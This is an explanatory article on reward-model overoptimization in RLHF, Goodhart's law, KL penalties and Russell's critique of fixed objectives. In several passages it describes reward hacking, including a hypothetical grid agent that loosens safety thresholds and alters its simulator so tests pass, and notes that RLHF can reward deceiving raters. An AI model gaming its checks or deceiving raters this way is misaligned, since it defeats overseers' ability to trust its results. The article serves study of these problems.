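# Reward-model overoptimization and Stuart Russell's objection to RLHF

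## What is Russell's objection, and what in RLHF is fixed?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially chatbots, on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it when nobody can write down what makes a response good but most people can recognize a good one. People compare the system's responses, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the system to produce responses that this network scores highly. The score only approximates human judgment. If developers train the system too hard to raise the score, the responses can get worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

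Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has argued for about a decade that machines should not pursue fixed objectives. In Russell's view, a safe machine stays uncertain about what people want and keeps learning it from them. Applied to RLHF, this view leads to the objection that the method learns a proxy for human wishes, freezes it and treats it as the goal. This wording is a paraphrase of Russell's position.

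### How RLHF works

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who has kept a deposit. The chatbot is already a working language model, which researchers call the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The developers sample two responses from it. Response A is a confident letter to the landlord that cites a law. Response B asks which country the user lives in, because the law differs, and offers some general advice. A paid rater reads both and picks A. The comparison data consists of many thousands of such choices on all sorts of prompts.

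Next the developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). The usual recipe assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rate players from the results of their games:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

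Fitting means adjusting the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, that is, to minimize the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

If the network gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, it predicts that raters will choose A about 82% of the time. A rater who chooses A adds 0.20 to the loss, while one who chooses B adds 1.70, and the fitting then pulls the two scores closer together. The prediction and the loss depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both scores would change neither.

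The 82% describes how raters would split, but it doesn't indicate how far to trust the scores. A network could output 2.0 and 0.5 whether it was fitted to ten thousand comparisons of tenancy advice or to none.

The last step trains the policy. The chatbot writes responses to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually maximize the average of

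r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the initial policy's, and λ sets how strongly that change is penalized. The reward model's weights stay fixed throughout this step, and within a single round no rater reviews the policy's new outputs. If the comparisons favored confident letters over questions, the policy learns to write confident letters, even for the user in a country where the cited law does not apply.

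### Russell's case against fixed objectives

Russell rejects what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people supply an objective and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve it. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes the same pattern in control theory, statistics and economics. The model works for chess, where checkmate fully defines winning. Outside such settings, people can seldom state everything they care about, and a capable machine will sacrifice whatever they left out. Russell calls this the King Midas problem. One of his favorite examples is the social media feed. He argues that an algorithm with the objective of maximizing clicks can do better by making its users more predictable than by finding what suits them.

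In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed a replacement based on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

An assistance game formalizes these principles. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025), which Russell co-wrote, defines it as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function. Each game starts with a random draw of reward parameters θ, which encode the human's goal. In a coding task, θ might be a set of tests that the finished program should pass. Only the human knows θ, so the assistant must choose its actions based on the current state and both players' past actions. At each time step, both players act and receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R;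 θ), and they jointly try to maximize the expected discounted sum of these rewards. Because the assistant's reward depends on θ, which it cannot see, everything the human does, including correcting the assistant, is useful evidence about θ.

Quanta Magazine illustrates the point with a version of the "off-switch game", which Russell and colleagues devised. A robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. It estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10. Doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can also propose the booking and let Harriet call it off. If every value in the range is equally likely, she will approve 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves will be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. That is 8 more than booking without asking, because Harriet stops the bad bookings. In general, if U is the value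 to Harriet, the expectation of max(U, 0) is at least as large as both E[U] and 0, and it is larger than both whenever U could be either positive or negative. The same arithmetic applies to letting Harriet switch the robot off. The advantage disappears once the robot is certain of the sign of U, and it shrinks if Harriet is a poor judge of her own interests.

But uncertainty alone does not produce this behavior. Russell concedes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a machine that can never receive further evidence loses nothing by averaging over all the objectives it thinks possible and pursuing the average as if it were certain. A robot with no way of reaching Harriet should book the room. Averaging goes wrong only when more evidence could arrive, so Russell says the main difference between the old model and the new one is a flow of preference information from people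 to machines at "run-time". Adding error bars to a reward model would therefore not by itself satisfy him. There would also have to be a way to reduce the uncertainty later, and the machine would have to be able to act on what it learned.

### What Russell has said about RLHF

In July 2023 Russell testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) describes RLHF as a process in which thousands of people rank a chatbot's answers and the system learns "a quality metric for answers" from the rankings. Russell credited the method with making harmful answers rarer, "although not to zero". But he called RLHF and related methods "highly porous" as a safety measure, and in a comparison with nuclear power plants added that "they leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". His objection here is to unreliability, not to a frozen target. A footnote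 adds that assistance games "include RLHF as a special case".

The footnote does not explain how. A natural reading is that RLHF is an assistance game in which the human moves only at the beginning, by comparing responses, and the machine then acts without learning anything more. Russell's objection would then be that the learning stops too early.

Russell's remarks in *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, a 2023 talk posted online that April, are consistent with this. He said that the word "alignment" suggests that people align the machine "and then off they go". He thought this was "never going to happen in practice", because machines will always be considerably uncertain about human preferences, including preferences about situations that no human has yet experienced.

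Russell returned to the theme in October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision, in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian summary of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell called perfect alignment unattainable and rejected the idea that alignment is a one-time process after which people can leave the system to work by itself. He also regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014. In that summary he is criticizing the standard model as a whole, so applying the criticism to RLHF is an inference, though a reasonable one.

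*AssistanceZero* comes closest to stating the objection outright. Laidlaw and colleagues write that RLHF "does not encourage models to maintain *uncertainty* about a user's goals", because training rewards single responses that raters like, which discourages a chatbot from asking a clarifying question or hedging. The deposit example shows how this could happen. Response B might well lead to the better outcome two messages later, but the rater judges one message, and A looks more finished. *AssistanceZero* also objects that raters can be fooled, so RLHF can reward deception. An assistance game removes that particular incentive because the payoff depends on θ itself, not on anyone's rating. Laidlaw and colleagues use this approach to build an assistant for the video game Minecraft.

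### Four claims in one objection

The objection bundles together four claims that need different kinds of support:

1. The training target is a proxy.
2. It stays fixed while training optimizes the policy.
3. It carries no uncertainty.
4. The deployed model does not treat people's wishes as uncertain.

RLHF's target is a proxy because of how developers make it. They train a network, the reward model, to fit a sample of choices by a particular group of raters, who read quickly and had only the text in front of them. Nobody in the debate disputes this. Experiments are needed to find out how far the proxy departs from what people want and whether the gap grows with more optimization.

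The reward model is also clearly fixed during a single round of training. Many developers run several rounds, collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model between rounds. For them it is fixed only temporarily, so the objection has to be about how long each round lasts and how much the policy changes during it.

In standard RLHF, the reward model outputs a single number, and training uses that number without accounting for uncertainty. But *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) cites alternatives going back at least to 2023, including ensembles of reward models with a penalty for uncertainty, probabilistic reward models, and a method that consults a stronger language model when the reward model's uncertainty is high. So the claim that RLHF ignores uncertainty is true of the standard method but not of RLHF in general.

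The claim about the deployed model concerns how a finished chatbot behaves, so inspecting the training recipe cannot settle it. Even if a chatbot's weights are frozen, the user can say that the letter cites the wrong country's law, and the next response can take account of it. The user has then provided preference information at run-time, in Russell's sense. If raters had consistently preferred response B, ordinary RLHF would have produced a chatbot that asks questions, even with a fixed, overconfident reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues give a good reason to expect chatbots to ask too few questions, but how many they actually ask is an empirical matter.

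Russell's alternative, assistance games, also has fixed parts. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), a machine in an assistance game defers to correction instead of optimizing against a fixed target, but it still works within a fixed model of human preferences that includes uncertainty as a parameter. The machine can be unsure which utility function a person has, but not whether the person has one, and if some human values are truly incommensurable, no such function exists. *The Specification Trap* concludes: "Russell's framework reduces closure but does not eliminate it." That seems right, so the question becomes which parts stay fixed and for how long.

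### The replies of Shah and Turner

Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's whom the podcast TalkRL introduces as a research scientist at DeepMind, thinks the criticism is partly out of date. When Russell called for a change in the whole way people do AI, he was criticizing the practice of writing reward functions by hand. RLHF has since replaced much of that practice, and Shah notes that much of the early work on RLHF was done at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell co-founded. Shah gives Russell credit for this. Today's chatbots also look much more like assistants than autonomous agents. Shah considers that a successful prediction, though he thinks the research on assistance games probably did little to make it come true.

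Shah also separates the problem of what an AI system should do from the problem of how to make it do that. Assistance games address the first and deep learning addresses the second, so developers could use deep learning to solve assistance games. Shah considers the second problem more pressing and is mildly against putting more work into assistance games.

Shah's reply is a strong answer to anyone who says RLHF simply fits the standard model. The reward model learns from people what makes a good reply about deposits, as Russell's third principle requires, instead of being given a formula. But it stops learning before the optimization begins. The reply therefore does not refute the last three claims, which separate RLHF from an assistance game that runs for as long as the machine does.

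Alex Turner, who spent two summers at Russell's center, goes after the word "goal". Turner argues that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as specifying what a trained system wants. In the simplest form of the training step, the algorithm changes the policy's weights in proportion to

(r(x, y) − baseline) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y. The gradient on the right points in the direction that makes the response more likely. The reward only determines how big a step to take, and whether to take it forwards or backwards. Turner accordingly compares reward to a learning rate set separately for each piece of data. It shapes the circuits that end up in the network, and those circuits need not contain any representation of the reward, let alone a desire for it. A chatbot trained on the deposit example may acquire a habit of writing confident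 letters without having "score well with the reward model" as an aim. Turner also thinks, with moderate confidence, that assistance games are mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning, which is further than Shah will go.

If Turner is right, the phrase "treats it as the goal" confuses the target of a training process with the aims of the resulting model. Russell's own testimony gives this some support. After describing the King Midas problem, Russell said that the situation with language models is worse, since "we don't even know what their objectives are". The first three claims are unaffected, because they concern only the training process. The worry about overoptimization also remains, since a habit that training instilled because it scored well can be just as bad for the user as a goal. But Turner's argument rules out inferring, just from a fixed, overconfident reward model, that the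 chatbot is itself fixed on one objective and sure of it.

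## What happens when a policy is optimized hard against a fixed reward model?

To measure the harm from optimizing a policy against a fixed reward model, researchers could keep asking people whether the responses are actually improving. Doing this thoroughly would require very many human judgments and be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a second reward model and treated its scores as the truth. Most later work on overoptimization starts from their results.

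### A reward model in place of people

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models with RLHF. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion.

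Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy reward model in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning (RL). Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights unchanged and returns whichever of n responses has the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. RL changes the weights, and the KL divergence grows as training continues. They set the KL penalty to zero in every RL run except those that studied the penalty itself.

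One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10 and a small proxy, the selected answer was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an explanation of potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single prompts vary erratically like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model can also be wrong, since it scored the pothole answer above the sponge.

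### Where the curves peak

On average, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average reward to zero, wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two formulas fit the gold reward well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α measures how quickly optimization helps at first, and β measures how strongly it hurts later.

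Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. They did not test the RL formula this way, although it also extrapolated well from low to higher KL. The RL formula cannot hold very close to the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

The gold reward peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For RL, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β · exp(α/β − 1), or β times the distance.

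With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.4, the RL formula gives these values:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |

By the last row, the policy is no better than it was before training, and further optimization makes it worse. The policy gains about four fifths of the peak reward in the first 4 nats and the rest over the next 16.

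### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were safer to optimize against. In RL, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for all proxy sizes, while β fell roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Small changes in β have a large effect. In the invented example, lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the gold-reward peak from 20 to 106 nats and raise its value from 1.79 to 3.09.

More data also helped, but only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives an average loss of 0.693. Proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons reached 0.686. Training on the same comparisons four times only lowered the loss to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

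Policy size made surprisingly little difference to overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The study tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

Each of these distances applies only to the method it was measured with. RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and RL reached a higher peak gold reward.

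### What the experiment holds fixed

Gao and colleagues deliberately kept the proxy fixed, so their curves measure how much is lost when the target stays the same while the policy changes, which is the second claim in the objection. They do not test the third claim, because no run used a proxy that estimated its own uncertainty, such as an ensemble. The results therefore cannot show whether such a proxy would have done better. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy during optimization, but they did not run that experiment.

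The gold model is fixed too, whereas real people change their minds and discover preferences when they meet something new. The experiment also leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters' labels were wrong, so a reward model that matched them perfectly would still have been a bad target. The proxies and the gold model were all built on GPT-3, so they may share blind spots that people do not have. For these reasons the study probably understates how far a policy can drift from what people want, though its results don't show by how much.

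### Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues interpret the curves using Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens.

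*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise, and each extra point of proxy reward brings on average only

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of gold reward. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, that is 0.8 points. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues accordingly use this kind of error to explain why α is lower than the slope of the proxy reward.

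*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the policy outside the range where the proxy was accurate. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, and an optimized policy will write answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main reason the curve turns down, and so the main source of β. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behavior can change sharply once a system leaves familiar conditions.

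In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like noise in their data. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the formulas might not hold for stronger ones.

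Gao and colleagues' explanation of the downturn is plausible, but no experiment in their study isolates it. Noise can also make the curve turn down if it has thick enough tails. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed that when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, a few enormous errors dominate the top of the ranking, and the proxy and the truth are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such tails in reward models and found the scores consistent with light-tailed error, which favors Gao and colleagues' explanation.

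If that explanation is right, a reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much optimization it can withstand. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy matters among the best responses, where an optimized policy ends up. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence to the contrary: reward models with equal validation loss withstood best-of-n optimization about equally well, whatever their combination of model size and training data.

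Not every flawed proxy produces a hump. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the eventual decline a "structural guarantee", which is too strong. Wahi (2026) gives a counterexample in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A proxy that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks the responses perfectly, and optimizing it does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favor the responses that optimization makes more common.

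### The same curve without a reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It relies on the fact that the policy π that maximizes the usual KL-penalized reward has a known form: π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ), where π₀ is the initial policy. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

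The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss and fits the policy directly to people's choices.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. These win rates also rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose limits on KL, performance often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The RL formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula, so the rise and fall is better established than either formula.

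Direct methods such as DPO train the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. Those comparisons leave much of the policy's behavior undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and two contradictory comparisons, one ranking the first response above the second and the other ranking the second above the first. The DPO loss is lowest whenever these two responses are equally likely. A policy can minimize the loss by splitting its probability equally between them, or by putting nearly all of it on the third response, which appears in neither comparison. Replacing the reward model with a direct method therefore does not answer Russell's objection.

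Smaller models overoptimized sooner in these experiments, whereas Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference. The two findings are compatible because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model.

Human ratings of existing texts, including summaries and translations, also provide some evidence. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) gradually shifted weight toward the texts with high proxy scores. For small shifts, quality grows in proportion to the shift and KL divergence grows with its square, so quality grows with the square root of KL. Adding the next term gives a gain of Ad + Bd², in the notation used here, which has the same form as the best-of-n law. This formula predicted the gain on held-out items better than simpler rules did. But the study only went up to a KL of 0.1 nats, so its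 results support the beginning of the curve and don't show whether it peaks.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal-reasoning model became less accurate during RL training. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats. By the end of the full run, the model's answers to 141 of 320 test questions had changed from right to wrong, and only 4 had changed from wrong to right. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. A developer can't assume that a KL divergence of 20 nats, or any other figure from a different setting, is safe.

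### How far more comparisons help

A defender of frozen reward models could suggest collecting much more data before freezing them. Gao and colleagues found that data helped but did not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Treat the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and carries no information about the others, so the best that any policy can do is find the best response among those 2M. The expected maximum of m normal draws grows only as σ√(2 log m). The KL divergence K imposes a separate limit of σ√(2K). Together these give

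gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, moving the policy further cannot raise this ceiling.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each could achieve on new prompts. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels, and about 95% or more when noise had reversed a third of the labels. Lines in M or √M fitted far worse. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

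Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M), the term on which the achievable gain depends, by only about a quarter, from 2.83 to 3.55. This weakens the case for gathering more data before training, but it does not show that learning during or after training would do better. The theory assumes that researchers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. They also used no human labels and trained no policies. Instead, they selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written.

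### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

The policies in these experiments were weak compared with the machines that worry Russell. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes the opposite extreme, an agent that knows its environment and chooses whatever policy maximizes a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. In the paper's imagined example, an agent writes software for an electricity grid to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The designers could forbid this trick once they knew of it, but they could not list every such trick in advance.

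Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the expected result is to stay above a safety threshold V:

information ≥ (1/p) · KL(Bernoulli(V) ‖ Bernoulli(ε))

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and ε is slightly above the true reward from optimizing an arbitrary objective. With the invented values V = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p = one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so the designers would need billions of comparisons.

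The theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Human preferences violate this assumption, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of outcomes with equal value and argue that the required information would remain enormous, but they allow no generalization between clusters. The dispute is over how well a learned reward model generalizes, so the theorem identifies a danger without showing that RLHF faces it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots with frozen weights are also not explicitly maximizing a reward when people use them.

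They also prove a counterpart, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, an agent can improve on the starting point even with a proxy that carries very little information, provided it optimizes that proxy only gently. This matches the rising part of the curve Gao and colleagues measured. Both theorems apply to an objective the designers set once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect an agent to do better if it keeps updating the objective from feedback and asks about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave open when this would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

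## Do KL penalties and fresh human feedback solve the problem?

Developers rely mainly on the KL penalty and iterated RLHF to keep a policy off the falling part of the curve. In iterated RLHF, they retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons between rounds.

### What the penalty does to a policy

The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized reward has the form on which DPO relies. It multiplies each response's initial probability, π₀(y | x), by exp(proxy reward/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

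π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses to the prompt. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

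Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a good answer, a mediocre one, and a rare one so padded with legal citations that the reward model badly overrates it. Their initial probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, their proxy rewards are 1, 0.5 and 3, and their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The formula then gives:

| λ | Good | Mediocre | Padded | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True value |
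|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.743 |
| 3 | 52% | 44% | 4% | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.748 |
| 1 | 52% | 32% | 16% | 0.22 | 1.16 | 0.726 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 10% | 62% | 1.81 | 2.19 | 0.559 |

A strong penalty prevents the collapse in the last row, but it also prevents most of the possible improvement. No λ raises the true value above 0.748, although a policy that always gave the good answer would score 0.9. The proxy reward rises steadily down the table, so a developer who saw only that column would choose the worst policy. Choosing λ well requires outside evidence of what people think of the responses.

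### The penalty in practice

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, subtracted λ log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), whose average is the KL penalty, from each response's score. The researchers either kept λ constant or adjusted it during training to hold the KL divergence near a chosen value. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that human ratings were poor with λ at 0 or 2 and best with λ around 0.01 to 0.02. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used 0.02 and 0.03 after a brief search.

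No single value of the KL penalty coefficient, λ, is right for every setup, partly because reward models score on different scales. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), overall performance dropped sharply as λ shrank with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but held up much better with a 70-billion-parameter one. Scores on one benchmark were highest at the smallest λ tested, but they were a poor check on overoptimization because the benchmark used GPT-4 as the judge and the reward models had also been trained on GPT-4's preferences.

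Coefficients this small would hardly restrain a policy that reached the optimum. With λ = 0.02, one extra point of proxy reward multiplies a response's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. A real policy's behavior must therefore depend heavily on when its developers stop training.

Gao and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. Changing the penalty coefficient λ did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Penalized policies had higher proxy rewards there, so the gap between the two rewards was larger. The penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. Their algorithm also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent versions, so even their unpenalized runs were somewhat constrained.

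The penalty is still standard in accounts of RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) presents it as the common remedy for a policy that drifts and exploits an imperfect reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) also includes the penalty, to keep the policy close to the reward model's training data, but allows λ to be zero.

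That reason for the penalty mostly does not apply when a program checks the answers, as it can in mathematics and coding. The checker did not learn from a sample of responses, so it does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from one. Some developers of reasoning models therefore leave out the penalty, which can also keep the policy from finding new solutions. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weakened it where the initial model gave no next token a high probability. On an arithmetic task, this did slightly better than the standard penalty, though the error margins were wide. But a checker is still a proxy. Code can pass every test and still be badly written, or pass only because the policy exploited a gap in the tests.

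### When staying close is not enough

A small KL divergence protects users only if a small change in the policy cannot exploit a large error in the reward model. Kwa and colleagues proved that a small change can do so when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme score shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the initial policy's responses exceed a proxy score of t with probability 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least about 10 points to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 adds just as much, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. The policy answers nearly every prompt as before, so its average true value need not improve.

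When the reward model's errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, the KL penalty works as intended, and gradually relaxing it keeps improving the policy. In one of the apparently light-tailed reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, a policy that gave the highest-scoring text they could find in 1% of its responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

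But if the errors were light-tailed and independent, the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments should never have started to fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of true value, and that the features that earn a response an undeserved score also tend to make it worse. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues conclude that, in either case, the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

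Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty. They start from a proxy whose correlation with the true reward, ρ, is positive among the initial policy's responses. With each σ the standard deviation of a reward under that policy, they prove that

true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π/π₀ over the new policy's responses, minus 1. In the three-response example, ρ is 0.34. At λ = 3 the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.0035, and the actual gain is 0.0045. At λ = 1 the bound is negative, and the policy is in fact worse than the initial one.

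This result suggests penalizing √χ² instead of KL. The difference matters most for responses that were once rare. A response that has become 30 times more likely counts as 30 in the average used to compute χ², but only as log 30, about 3.4, in the average used to compute KL.

In an RLHF experiment that treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward, the initial policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty ended at 9.16, while the median was 16.94 with the new penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. Both penalties prevented a collapse, and the difference between them was smaller than the spread of the KL results across repeated runs, which was 0.27. The collapse without a penalty is consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal distances from the initial policy.

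Laidlaw and colleagues found larger differences in tasks with many steps, where small changes in each action can add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy could choose nearly the same doses as the initial policy at each step and still push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the situations the policy reached worked much better there than penalizing changes in its individual actions. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives single answers, but they may differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

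### Does the penalty make RLHF uncertain?

Without a penalty, the optimal policy would give only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward model were perfect. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains how the penalty prevents this. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. The formula for π* does the same, with the initial policy as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the evidence. A large λ makes the evidence weak, so the policy changes little.

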